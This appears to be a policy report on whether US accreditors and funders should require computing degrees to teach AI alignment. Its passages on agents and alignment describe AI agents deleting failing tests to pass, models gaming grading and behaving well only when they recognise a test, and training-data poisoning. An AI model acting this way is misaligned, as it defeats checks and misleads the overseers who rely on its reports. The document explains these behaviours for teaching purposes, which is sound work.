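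Another criticism is that ignorance seldom causes misconduct. More than half of the trainees whom federal investigators found responsible for misconduct described some kind of stress in their confessions. A course on authorship and data does little for a student who knows a result is false but faces a grant deadline. Participants in the focus groups of *Stakeholders' perspectives on research integrity training practices* thought supervisors shape young researchers' everyday conduct, and wanted training for supervisors too. This view agrees with Anderson's results on mentoring and gives less support to a rule aimed at students.

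In 2022 Congress extended NSF's training requirement to faculty and added training in mentorship. This is sensible because supervisors set the deadlines and decide what happens to a student who brings them an inconvenient result. But Anderson and colleagues studied the mentoring that scientists received in the normal course of their work, and did not test courses that teach professors how to mentor. A professor can complete a mentorship module online, and NSF does not ask whether their students notice any difference.

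## How AI and alignment are taught and required today

Neither ABET nor the two American research funders require anyone to learn about AI alignment. But ABET has been trying to add AI to its computing criteria since 2024, starting with computer science degrees.

### The dropped proposal for computer science

On 19 July 2024 ABET's computing commission released proposed changes to the program criteria for computer science. One would have required "substantial coverage" of AI, giving it the same status as algorithms and programming languages. The criteria now in force do not mention AI, so a student can earn an accredited computer science degree without studying it.

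AI was one of six topics that the marked-up text in ABET's *2025-2026 Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* would have added. AI and software engineering would have needed substantial coverage, while students would have needed "exposure" to specialised platforms, graphics, human-computer interaction and sustainable computing. The number of named subject areas would have risen from nine to 15, but the minimum of 40 credits in computer science would have stayed the same. When ABET added security and several other topics in 2017, it cut the required mathematics and science to make room. This time the mathematics requirement stayed at 15 credits.

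CSAB's board voted on 1 February 2025 not to advance any of the changes, more than four months before the comment period closed. ABET's Computing Area Delegation formally removed the proposal on 24 October 2025 (CSAB, 2025). CSAB gave public feedback as its only reason, and nobody seems to have published the comments.

Two later decisions suggest that departments objected to the length of the list more than to AI. On the day the delegation removed the proposal, it also opened comment on separate criteria for AI degrees. In July 2026 the commission approved a new proposal for computer science that appears to shorten the list, replacing the five topics that now need "exposure" with a general requirement for additional fundamental topics that provide breadth. Each department could choose whether to include AI. Some departments may also have doubted that they had enough staff to teach AI to every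 student, but there is no published evidence on that.

The 2024 proposal would not have required any teaching on alignment, and a traditional course on search and logic could have satisfied it. But it would have given nearly every student in an accredited computer science degree some teaching on AI, and an AI course is the easiest place to fit a lesson on alignment.

### New criteria for AI degrees

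ABET made CSAB the lead society for degrees in AI and machine learning in October 2024. CSAB could not then say when the criteria would be ready. The commission approved a final text of the criteria in July 2026. CSAB (2026) expected the delegation to adopt it on 6 November, for use from autumn 2027, but no announcement of the result seems to have appeared by early December.

If the delegation did adopt it, AI degrees will have gone from no criteria to compulsory ones in three years. Security took six years to get from its own area in the curriculum guidelines to the first compulsory reviews. The comparison makes ABET look a little faster than it is, because criteria for a new kind of degree are easier to pass. The AI criteria apply only if a department puts "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or something similar in a degree's title and then asks for accreditation, so no existing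 computer science degree has to change.

Under the text in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), students need at least 42 credits of AI and computing, about a third of a typical American degree. These must cover seven fundamental topics:

- the foundations of AI, such as reasoning and search
- programming, data structures and algorithms
- data and knowledge engineering
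- machine learning
- the design and implementation of AI solutions
- the infrastructure that AI systems run on
- "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI"

Students also need more advanced work, at least one area of application, and nine credits of mathematics and statistics.

The commission's text differs in several places from the draft the delegation released for comment, which is in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2025).

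| Requirement | Draft, October 2025 | Commission's text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What graduates can do | Design and implement AI-based solutions | Design, implement and evaluate them |
| Minimum coursework | 42 credits of AI | 42 credits of AI and computing |
| Infrastructure topic | Architecture and infrastructure | Also covers workflows and the running of AI systems in use |
| Ethics topic | "Ethics and responsible AI" | "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" |
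| Major project | Required | Removed |
| Mathematics and statistics | Includes data visualisation | Leaves it out |

The project probably disappeared because the general criteria have required one in every bachelor's computing degree since autumn 2026.

The added word "evaluate" could matter most for alignment. It is part of a student outcome, so departments will have to assess whether graduates can judge how well an AI system works. An alignment researcher would want students to ask whether a system pursues the goal its developers intended, including in situations they did not test. But a department could meet the outcome by teaching students to measure something much simpler, such as how often a program labels photographs correctly.

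Departments must cover the topic "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" but need not assess it. Neither the draft nor the later text mentions alignment or AI safety. A teacher could cover alignment under this heading, but could equally use it for biased hiring software, privacy law and defences against hackers. The word "secure" doesn't show that alignment is included, because security teaching usually starts by assuming an attacker.

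ABET's criteria for some other degrees are more specific. Its data science criteria require "data ethics including legitimate use and algorithmic fairness", and its cybersecurity criteria list eight areas of security with a short description of each. Departments that offer AI degrees will have to guess what reviewers expect under the ethics heading, as computer science departments did under CSAB's early criteria.

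### Responsible use of AI in every computing degree

A third proposal would reach far more students because it would apply to every computing degree that ABET accredits. These degrees must already teach the "techniques, skills, and tools" of computing practice, and in July 2026 the commission approved adding "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to that requirement. The delegation was due to release the change at its November meeting for a year of comment, and CSAB expects final action in autumn 2027. On ABET's usual timetable, reviewers would first apply it in 2028–29 and reach the last departments in 2033–34.

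As with security, the drafters put AI in the general criteria. But they attached it to the item on tools, and the natural reading is that students should use AI sensibly in their own work. A department might teach them useful habits, such as checking code that an assistant wrote, keeping clients' data out of a chatbot, and admitting when they had help.

Alignment is more about how an AI system behaves than how people use it, but the two overlap when a developer delegates work to an AI agent. An agent told to make all the tests pass can follow that instruction literally by deleting a failing test. A developer who knows that agents sometimes do this will check how the agent got the tests to pass. The proposed wording allows programs to teach this but does not require it.

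The commission also proposed defining "professional responsibilities", a phrase already in the ethics outcome, as obligations to individuals, organisations, society and the environment, "expressed through established codes of professional ethics and conduct". This definition might do more for alignment than the change on AI. Under the ACM's 2018 code, computing professionals should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems, and a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict should be reassessed frequently or not deployed. A department that taught and assessed that passage would come close to teaching why alignment matters. But the code is long, and the definition does not require departments to choose that passage. McNamara and colleagues also found no effect on people's decisions when they showed them the code.

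ABET also has a general statement on AI, which deals mostly with accreditation. It bars AI from replacing human judgement in any part of a review and lets the commissions decide whether to add AI topics to their criteria.

### AI in the 2023 curriculum guidelines

Accreditors have usually borrowed topics from the curriculum guidelines, so CS2023's treatment of AI is a fair indication of what a future rule might contain. The guidelines divide topics into levels. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) defines the "CS core" as what every computer science graduate must know. The "KA (knowledge area) core" is for students who study a subject in more depth.

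AI is one of 17 knowledge areas and has 12 of the 270 CS core hours, or 4.4 per cent. ACM's chapter on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, divides the 12 hours as follows.

| Unit | CS core hours | KA core hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 2 | 1 |
| Search | 2, plus 3 counted under algorithms | 6 |
| Representing knowledge and reasoning | 1, plus 1 counted under mathematics | 2 |
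| Machine learning | 4 | 6 |
| Applications and societal impact | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 18 |

Seven other units, including robotics, planning and language processing, have no core hours at all.

The four hours on machine learning must cover the main kinds of learning, a simple statistical method, data preparation, model testing, the basic idea of neural networks and the ethics of machine learning. Students learn how a neural network trains "without details of the calculations". Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train the network, is taught only in the KA core.

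In the three hours on applications and societal impact, students work through one use of AI, such as in medicine, and get an overview of image generators and of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They also survey the effects of AI on society under six headings. One heading, "Human autonomy and oversight/regulations/legal requirements", is the closest the core comes to alignment. If a teacher gave equal time to everything on the list, human oversight and the law would together get about ten minutes.

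The word "alignment" does not appear in the chapter, but several parts cover closely related topics. Students should learn how to handle "underspecified or ill-posed problems" and be able to describe some ways generative models fail. The core also introduces agents that act on goals or on a utility function, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is, but the chapter doesn't cover what such an agent does when somebody writes the wrong function. The optional material includes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out a person's goals by watching what they do. Alignment researchers have long studied this as an alternative to writing goals by hand.

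The KA core's deeper treatment of language models covers attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another, and the use of very large training sets. The chapter leaves out the later stage in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, where much of the alignment problem arises.

The chapter's suggested AI course has the same emphasis. It has 38 hours: four on fundamental issues, nine on search, four on representing knowledge, 12 on machine learning, five on probability and four on societal impact. Teachers are meant to spread the societal impact hours through the course, so that students discuss the consequences of a method as they learn it. Harvard and Toronto take the same approach with their embedded modules. But a teacher who runs late can easily drop a discussion that has no session of its own.

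These choices reflect when the committee was writing. It finished its first draft before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and added language models to the core afterwards. It described the result as "as current as we can make it in 2023" and called it imperative for teachers to consider newer developments. The guidelines therefore allow a class on alignment but don't require one.

It is unclear how closely departments follow these guidelines. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) found no documentation of any university applying them as a whole. It cites another 2026 study that found existing AI courses fit CS2023 well, but that study only counted words and grouped courses with similar names.

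### What AI degrees require

Muzny and colleagues also made the most complete survey of American AI programmes so far. They built software to search the websites of 569 universities, which produced 86 per cent of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. A language model sorted the pages, and people checked the results. In April 2026, 249 of the universities, or 44 per cent, had at least one undergraduate AI programme. They offered 73 majors, 89 minors and 118 concentrations, which are specialisms within another degree.

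The number of majors is growing fast. The software had found 62 in late January, less than three months earlier, though better searching may explain some of the increase. An earlier Stanford count found 19 American universities with a bachelor's degree in AI in 2023, and 104 graduates that year.

The researchers could read the full requirements for 66 of the majors. Of these, 92 per cent required a general AI course and 77 per cent a machine learning course. Thirty-eight per cent of the majors required a course on ethical or responsible AI, as did 24 per cent of the 87 minors they examined. About a third of the majors required all three courses.

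These figures probably understate how much teaching on ethics students get, since a department can teach it inside other courses. Cable's count of security requirements had the same weakness. The figures also don't show how many students learn about alignment. The survey sorted AI courses into more than a dozen types, such as robotics, computer vision and "Responsible/Ethical AI", but had no type for safety or alignment, so a compulsory course on alignment would have gone under ethics or "miscellaneous".

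ABET's new criteria would not force most of these majors to add credits. On average, the majors require 18 credits of specified AI courses, ten of AI electives and 19 of other computer science, which together exceed the 42-credit minimum. Requirements vary widely, though, and one major specified only three credits of AI. The criteria could have more effect on the majors without an ethics course, which would have to show reviewers where they cover the topic. But a university with an AI major can ignore ABET, as many leading computer science departments already do. The AI criteria would also not apply to most of the 118 concentrations, unless the degree title includes AI.

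### Governments

Several American states are writing rules on AI education, mostly for schools. Among those that Muzny and colleagues list, a New Jersey bill goes furthest on university teaching. Legislators reintroduced it in early 2026 after it failed to pass in the previous session. It would require school districts to teach about AI, and require the state's Secretary of Higher Education to develop model AI curricula for public colleges and universities. Judging from the summary, colleges would not have to adopt the curricula, and the summary doesn't mention safety or alignment. Georgia and Mississippi have worked on bills that would require high-school students to take some computer science.

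Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as it took effect in February 2025, required companies that provide or deploy AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The Act defines this to include awareness of the risks of AI and the harm it can cause. A company could reasonably teach its engineers about alignment to comply, but the article doesn't mention alignment, and it doesn't require universities to teach their students anything.

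No government appears to require computing degrees to teach alignment. The nearest American precedent is the research-ethics rule, which Congress made a condition of federal grants. A similar rule for alignment would cover only AI researchers with federal funding, and the companies that build the largest systems mostly fund their own research.

### University courses and textbooks

Universities that teach alignment mostly do so in elective courses. At Harvard, for example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a course on AI safety in autumn 2025. Nobody seems to have counted such courses or the students who take them. Like optional security courses before them, these electives attract students who are already interested, so they do little for those who will go on to deploy AI systems without having thought about what the systems might do wrong.

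Teachers who want to cover alignment now have a textbook for it. The most widely used introduction to AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, discusses the difficulty of giving a machine the right objective in its opening chapter. The fourth edition, from 2020, also has a chapter on the philosophy, ethics and safety of AI, but it is the 27th of 28, so a teacher who works through the book in order may never reach it. Norvig also sat on the committee that wrote the AI chapter of CS2023.

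Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, published the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* in 2024. It is free online and covers the control of individual AI systems, safety engineering, governance and competition between companies. A department could use a few pages of either book for a single class, or Hendrycks's for a whole course.

### Training outside universities

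In the available counts, most people who have had alignment training got it from organisations outside universities. The largest of these is probably BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Its courses take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Participants complete readings and short written exercises and discuss them in small groups.

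Most people start with a course on AI strategy and then specialise. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course requires applicants to know the basics of how developers train language models and to understand that gradient descent optimises a neural network for its reward. A computer science graduate who had studied only the CS2023 core might not qualify, because the core doesn't include gradient descent.

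The syllabus covers material that ethics and security courses do not normally include. *Technical AI Safety*, richiem's notes from taking the six-week course in 2025, groups this material by subject.

**Training safer models.** Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and they can train the model on people's ratings of its answers. They can also use Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. Participants study where such methods fail. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants a small amount of text in the training data, which can affect models of any size.

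**Evaluations.** Participants learn that ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to safety because they usually report an average, while safety depends on the worst cases. A model that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000 would score almost perfectly on a benchmark, but if it held ten million conversations a day, it would give that advice a thousand times daily. The course also covers how METR, an independent organisation, tests companies' models, and Anthropic's policy of adding safeguards as its models become more capable.

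**Deception and scheming.** A model might behave well in tests because it can tell that it is being tested. In the case that McNamara and colleagues used, Volkswagen engineers deliberately wrote software to do this. Training can produce the same behavior in a machine learning system without anyone writing it. Good test results are then weaker evidence that the system is safe. Most teachers would not think of this problem when they read "ethical and responsible AI."

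Afterwards, participants can apply to a "project sprint", in which they work with an alignment specialist to produce a small piece of research.

BlueDot Impact had 400 participants on its first AI safety course in 2022, and it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By late 2026 more than 10,000 people had taken its courses, so over half must have taken them since the start of 2025. The total includes courses on governance and biosecurity, so fewer people have studied technical alignment. For comparison, accredited American computer science programmes produce roughly 27,000 graduates a year. BlueDot had raised $71 million, much more than a university department would normally spend on one topic.

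Other programmes take fewer people for longer. ML4Good runs free eight-day residential courses, with one track for people with technical backgrounds and another for those interested in policy. It announced four more courses in Europe for summer 2026. ARENA, in London, spends about a month teaching programmers the engineering skills required for alignment research. MATS, in Berkeley and London, pairs each participant with an established researcher for about three months. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, had a record 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

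These organisations follow what happens to their students more closely than computing departments do. GovAI reports that in 2025 people from its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. BlueDot Impact lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute among its alumni's employers, and advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course".

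That figure is hard to interpret. BlueDot's advertisement does not define an impactful role, and there is no comparison with similar people who didn't take the course. Many applicants are already trying to move into AI safety, and some would have found a job anyway. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the size of the field. A quarter of 10,000 people is 2,500, and Dewi Erwan, who co-founded the organisation, estimated in a BlueDot Impact interview in October 2026 that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full time on making AI go well. BlueDot's alumni can't plausibly fill nearly all of those jobs. Either the 25 per cent covers only some courses or only the people who finish them, or "impactful roles" includes many jobs outside the field as Erwan counts it.

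Even an accurate figure would measure where people work, not whether the systems they build are safer. It would also be weak evidence about compulsory teaching, because people who spend 25 to 40 hours on an optional course already think that alignment matters, whereas a degree requirement would mostly reach students who have never considered it and some who resent having to study it.

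## What a requirement to teach alignment would need

People who take BlueDot's courses have chosen to study alignment, but a degree requirement would reach students who would never choose it. No accreditor has tried such a requirement, so the best evidence on how it would work comes from four earlier cases in which accreditors and funders made a topic compulsory.

### The four precedents compared

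| | Ethics in computing | Security in computing | Engineering reform (EC2000) | Research-ethics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 1966, the ACM's first code | 1988, the Morris worm; 2008, requests from industry | 1980s, employers' complaints | Late 1980s, misconduct scandals |
| Guideline | 1991, three months after the rule | 2013 | None; ABET held its own workshops | None; a report by the Institute of Medicine |
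| Rule | 1990 | Adopted 2017, compulsory 2019 | Adopted 1996, compulsory 2001 | NIH 1990, NSF 2010 |
| Who pushed | Teachers of computer ethics, members of the professional societies | Industry, then a committee of CSAB and ABET | Employers and engineering deans | The Institute of Medicine, then Congress |
| What researchers measured | Attitudes, choices in written dilemmas | Course catalogues, code written in experiments | Graduates' self-ratings, employers' opinions, students' concern for the public | Test scores, scientists' reports of their own conduct |
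| Effect found | Toronto's modules raised attitudes for a few months; McNamara and colleagues found that the ACM code changed no decisions | No comparison of graduates before and after; in Naiakshina and colleagues' experiment, no student protected passwords without being told to | Self-rated grasp of ethics rose by 0.46 standard deviations (Lattuca and colleagues); concern fell during the degree (Cech) | Modest gains in tests (Antes and colleagues); no clear overall effect on conduct (Anderson and colleagues) |

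It took between a few years and three decades to get from the first call to a compulsory rule, depending mostly on who could impose the rule. NIH already paid to train young scientists, so it could attach a condition to its grants, and the condition took effect about six months after NIH announced it. Computing had no accreditor before 1984, and after that each new rule needed the votes of volunteers, many from departments that would have to comply.

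Publicity about a disaster did not always produce a rule on the right subject. If Martin and Holz were right, news of computer viruses helped to make ethics compulsory in 1990, but security did not become compulsory until 2019. Perhaps people took the Morris worm as a lesson about hackers' morals more than about programmers' mistakes. After an accident caused by a misaligned AI system, accreditors might similarly add a rule on cybersecurity or the responsible use of AI, because both already have supporters and draft wording, and leave alignment out.

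NIH asked for eight hours of discussion. The other rule-makers let departments decide how much to teach, and departments tended to do what reviewers could check.

Nobody tested graduates before any of the four rules took effect, so even ABET's engineering study had to rely on graduates' memories. It isn't too late to test students before an alignment requirement takes effect.

The precedents suggest that a requirement needs six things to change what students can do: agreed content, trained teachers, teaching materials, employers who want the skill, a way to assess it, and an accreditor that reaches the relevant departments. Alignment meets the condition on materials fairly well and partly meets those on content and assessment. It falls well short on teachers, employer demand, and accreditation.

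### Whether the content is settled enough to examine

Security had a detailed guideline four years before ABET adopted its rule, so departments could look up what to teach. The 1990 ethics rule came before anyone had agreed on the content, which the ImpactCS Project was still trying to define in the mid-1990s. The AI chapter of the 2023 guidelines doesn't contain the word "alignment", so an alignment rule written now would start from nearly the same position as the ethics rule did.

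Sceptics have good reasons to think that alignment is too unsettled for an exam. Researchers disagree about how likely AI systems are to deceive their developers and whether current methods will work on more capable systems, so a teacher can't mark a student down for concluding that the danger is small. The practical material also dates quickly. BlueDot's syllabus covers individual companies' safety policies, which the companies can rewrite at any time. Alignment is also hard to define, because developers, users and the public can want different things from the same system. A philosopher and an engineer could teach quite different subjects under the same name.

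But accreditors required security even though nobody has found a way to make software secure. The requirement covered "principles and practices" and left departments to update the details. Alignment also has core material that doesn't depend on which training method companies use next, and teachers can mark students' answers on it.

One part of that core is the difference between a score and the purpose behind it. Suppose a delivery company trains a scheduling system to maximize the number of parcels marked as delivered by six o'clock. The system may learn to mark parcels as delivered while they are still in the van. An exam can give students a new score and ask how a system could raise it without doing the job, what change would close that loophole, and what loophole would remain.

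Another part is how little a good test result proves. If a system gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 conversations without a single failure. These are ordinary statistical calculations, but they assume that the system behaves the same way in the test as it will in use, and a system that can recognise a test may not. Students should be able to say which conclusions still hold if that assumption is false.

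Students can also learn to check how an AI agent made a program pass its tests.

This is enough for a few hours of compulsory teaching, and the content is settled enough to examine. Forecasts of catastrophe and the merits of particular research programmes are too unsettled to examine, so they belong in discussion, where students can disagree with the teacher without losing marks. A criterion could require coverage of "how AI systems can come to pursue goals their developers did not intend, and how to test for this". A lecture on privacy law would not satisfy that wording, though it could satisfy "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" in ABET's new criteria for AI degrees.

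Agreement on the details would normally come from the curriculum guidelines, but at their usual pace the next set is due in about 2033. If ABET then took as long as it did with security, compulsory reviews would begin in about 2039. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society could avoid the wait by publishing an interim revision, as they did in 2008.

### Teachers, materials and employers

Teaching materials are the easiest condition to meet, since the textbooks and BlueDot's reading list already exist. The main gap is short, tested exercises for students who have never trained a neural network. A lab exercise for these students would have to use something simple, such as a small simulated robot that they can train in a few minutes.

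Few computer science teachers have studied alignment, but the number who need to is fairly small. Two teachers from each of the 438 accredited computer science programmes would be 876 people, about a quarter of the number BlueDot trained in 2024. They might not volunteer, though, because Quinn's point about promotion and pay applies to alignment as much as to ethics.

ABET could in principle use its rules on faculty to support an alignment requirement. CSAB lists new language on the qualifications of faculty who oversee the curriculum among the changes that ABET's computing commission approved for comment in July 2026. But that language covers the people who control the degree as a whole, so a department could comply without employing anyone who understands alignment.

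Employer demand is harder to judge. The companies that build the largest AI models hire alignment researchers, but they employ a tiny share of computing graduates. Other employers may come to want alignment skills out of self-interest. When an AI agent deletes a test to make a program pass, the developer's employer gets the faulty program. That gives a manager a more direct reason to hire people who check the agent's work than to hire people trained in security. A software company's customers bear much of the cost of a data breach, and CISA's advisers found little evidence that companies lose business over one.

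Even so, this demand will affect students only when interviewers start testing for the skill. In 2023, teachers told CISA that employers still weren't asking for security skills.

### Assessing students who haven't been warned

If ABET made alignment a student outcome in the general criteria, all 673 accredited bachelor's programmes in computing would have new paperwork, and departments would probably resist. Making it a required topic instead would be more likely to pass, but less likely to change much.

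The password experiments also suggest that an ordinary exam would measure the wrong ability, because a question headed "alignment" tells students what to look for, as the researchers' instruction did.

A better study would use an ordinary programming assignment that students may complete with an AI agent. The teacher would arrange the files so that the agent can pass the tests either by fixing the program or by editing the test file. The department would then compare how many students notice and report an edited test file in classes with and without the alignment unit. Students would soon tell one another about the trick, so teachers would need many different traps. The study would need about as many people as the one proposed for the password task. Several universities could reach that number in a year and could begin before any requirement exists, which would provide the baseline that the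 earlier cases lacked.

### Which departments an accreditor can reach

ABET accreditation is a poor way to influence the people who build the most capable systems. Twelve of the 21 leading departments on Oudshoorn's list had no accredited computer science degree. ABET doesn't accredit doctorates, which many AI researchers hold, and many researchers took their first degrees in countries where few universities seek its approval.

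A requirement to teach alignment does better if the aim is to influence people who deploy AI systems in banks, hospitals and local government. Many of the roughly 27,000 people who graduate from accredited American programmes each year will supervise AI agents, even if they never train a model.

### The federal accreditation rule of October 2026

American accreditors also face a new federal rule, released in final form on 29 October 2026, that changes the conditions for recognition by the Department of Education from July 2027. Students can use federal grants and loans, worth more than $100 billion a year, only at institutions approved by a recognised accreditor. The department made no substantive changes to its August draft, according to *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026). Under the rule, recognised accreditors must consider a college's policies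 on academic freedom and intellectual diversity, and they may not enforce diversity requirements that the administration considers illegal. New accreditors no longer need to operate for two years before applying for recognition.

The department's senior official for higher education, Nicholas Kent, said that accreditors had acted as a "cartel" and that the rule would make them focus on results for students. Critics quoted in *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight* (Blake, 2026) expect the administration to use the rule as leverage over universities.

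The part of the new rule most relevant to ABET concerns accreditors of single subjects, many of which grew out of professional associations. These accreditors will have to show that they are independent, and they can no longer rely on an association for money, staff, technology or office space (Blake, 2026, *New Rule Changes the Future of Programmatic Accreditation*). The American Veterinary Medical Association has already announced that it will separate from the council that accredits veterinary schools.

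ABET is a federation of professional societies, so the rule would be a serious problem if it applied, but it appears not to. The Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA), a private body that also recognises accreditors, listed ABET in March 2019 as formerly recognised by both the council and the department. CHEA (2019) is the most recent list with a clear entry for ABET. CHEA explains that some accreditors can't be recognised because they don't give access to federal funds, and others choose not to apply. A university with an ABET-accredited degree gets access to student aid through another accreditor. Unless ABET has regained recognition since 2019, the new conditions don't apply to it.

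ABET would have to reorganise to qualify for federal recognition under the draft in the U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026). The draft would bar people who set an accreditor's standards from voting on whether to accredit a programme, and ABET's computing commission does both. The draft would also stop an accreditor from soliciting feedback from an affiliated professional association, but CSAB, which the professional societies founded, drafts most of ABET's computing criteria. An alignment requirement would depend on those societies, so it helps that ABET can operate without federal recognition.

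The rule could still have some indirect influence. It requires accreditors of whole universities to hold down compliance costs, and Republican policymakers accuse subject accreditors of adding unnecessary standards that make degrees longer and more expensive. A new required topic could draw the same complaint, although a few hours in an existing course would add no credits.

Now that new accreditors can enter more easily, someone could in theory found one for AI degrees and write alignment into its standards. But leading universities would have little reason to seek its accreditation, because the benefit of an accreditor being recognized is that the schools it accredits can get access to student aid, which leading universities already have.

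### A timetable, and a three-year forecast

If an alignment proposal followed the same schedule as ABET's current proposal on the responsible use of AI, one year later, its dates would be as follows.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The computing commission approves a draft | July 2027 |
| The Computing Area Delegation opens comment | Autumn 2027 |
| The commission approves a final text | July 2028 |
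| The delegation votes | Autumn 2028 |
| Reviewers first apply the rule | 2029–30 |
| Reviewers have reached about half the programmes | 2031–32 |
| Reviewers reach the last programme | About 2034–35 |

The last date follows from ABET's six-year review cycle, and the halfway date assumes that ABET spreads its reviews evenly.

This is close to the best case. It leaves about seven months for drafting, whereas the revision that added security took three years. ABET's 13-person committee for that revision presented drafts at conferences and workshops and ran several surveys, which drew more than 100 detailed critiques. If a committee began in January 2027 and took as long, the commission would vote on a draft in July 2030. Reviews would begin in 2032–33 and reach the last programme in 2037–38. The proposal could also fail, as the 2024 proposal on AI in computer science did.

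Supporters might get a requirement sooner by using the comment period on the responsible-use proposal to ask for a few added words on testing whether AI systems pursue their intended goals. ABET could add the words without another round of comment, and reviewers could then apply them from 2028–29, a year earlier than in the table. But the committee might consider alignment a new subject and ask for a separate proposal.

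Some forecasts leave very little time even for that. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A unit on alignment would cover this problem in its first hour.

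Three years from that speech is November 2029, in the academic year when reviewers would first apply the rule. Some departments would act sooner, since engineering departments seem to have responded to EC2000 before reviewers arrived. If half the accredited American programmes began teaching the topic in autumn 2028, about 13,500 people would graduate in 2029 having studied it. They would have been in their first jobs for a few months when Christiano's three years ended.

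An accreditation rule can do almost nothing about a takeover in the next three years. It could matter a good deal if the danger develops over 10 or 20 years, which is compatible with Christiano's "high risk". Someone who puts the chance of a three-year catastrophe at 40 per cent should value the rule at about 60 per cent of what it would otherwise be worth, a large reduction but no reason to abandon it. The stronger argument for delaying the rule is that the same few people would write it, train the teachers and run the quicker programmes, so anyone who takes short forecasts seriously should want them to do the quicker work first.

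### Objections to requiring it

Departments will say that the degree is full, as they said about ethics in the 1980s. Three hours on alignment would be about 1 per cent of the 270 core hours in the 2023 guidelines. Students also need some machine learning to follow those hours, and ABET doesn't yet require computer science students to learn any. Adding the guidelines' four hours on machine learning brings the total to seven, or 2.6 per cent. Departments would have to cut something to make room, though far less than for the ethics teaching that ImpactCS wanted. Supporters can answer this objection only by keeping the unit small, which limits what it can achieve.

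A more damaging objection is that a few hundred or a few thousand people, at a handful of companies, make most of the decisions about how to train and release the most capable systems. Teaching 27,000 graduates a year is an inefficient way to influence them, especially when the accreditor doesn't cover many of the universities where the companies recruit. Most of the decision-makers already know about alignment, and a lecture won't settle their disagreements about the size of the risk or reassure those who think a competitor will go ahead if they don't.

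This objection shows that an ABET rule would do little to prevent the worst outcomes directly. It is weaker against the argument that a rule would prevent ordinary damage, because thousands of people who may never have heard of the problem decide whether to give an AI agent access to a hospital's records or a company's payments. Wider teaching could also help indirectly, since regulators, auditors and journalists need technical staff who can tell when a company's safety claims don't follow from its tests.

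AI systems are also taking over the work that graduates would do. They write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research, so a student who enters university in 2029 may find few alignment problems left for a junior researcher to work on. That is a good reason not to design the requirement as research training. But people will still have to decide whether to accept what AI systems produce, at least for some time, and they need to know how such work can go wrong. If AI systems become better than people at checking one another's work, the teaching will become less useful for this too, but the same would then be true of most of a computing degree.

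Finally, some critics worry that safety skills make AI systems more capable. Training a model on people's ratings began partly as alignment research, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Engineers who learn to find a model's failures can use that skill to improve a product, and graduates of intensive safety courses sometimes join the companies racing to build stronger systems. The worry is reasonable for programmes that teach research engineering for a month or more. It is a weak objection to three hours on how scores go wrong, because students can already take a full course on training neural networks.

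### Other ways to get alignment taught

**Degree rules at a few departments.** A faculty can change its own requirements in a year or so without asking ABET. If the 12 unaccredited departments on Oudshoorn's list voted in spring 2027 to add a unit to a course that every student takes, teaching could start that autumn, two years before ABET's first reviews. Many people who work at AI companies come from these departments, so their votes would probably affect the most capable systems more than a rule covering several hundred others. The precedent from security is discouraging, since only one of Cable's 24 leading departments required a security course. But a unit of a few hours is a much smaller request, and students can ask for it themselves, as Cable did when he was at Stanford.

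**Training by employers.** Companies can train the people who are building AI systems now, and can start within weeks. They can also build the lesson into the job. An explicit instruction made a large difference in the password experiments, and a manager's standing instruction to inspect how an agent passed its tests might work similarly. The company can then check its records to see whether staff follow the instruction, which no university can do. But the company decides what to teach, and it has little reason to train staff to question a release it wants to make. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell a serious course from a video with a quiz.

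**Conditions on research grants.** NSF funds computer science, including at universities that ignore ABET, and its grants pay many doctoral students who later join AI companies. A condition on grants for AI research would therefore reach more of the people who go on to work on AI than an undergraduate rule. It could also take effect quickly, as NIH's training requirement did in 1990. Funders would do better to require hours of discussion, as NIH does, than to copy NSF's certificates, although the evidence that such training improves conduct is weak under either system. The condition would not cover companies' own research.

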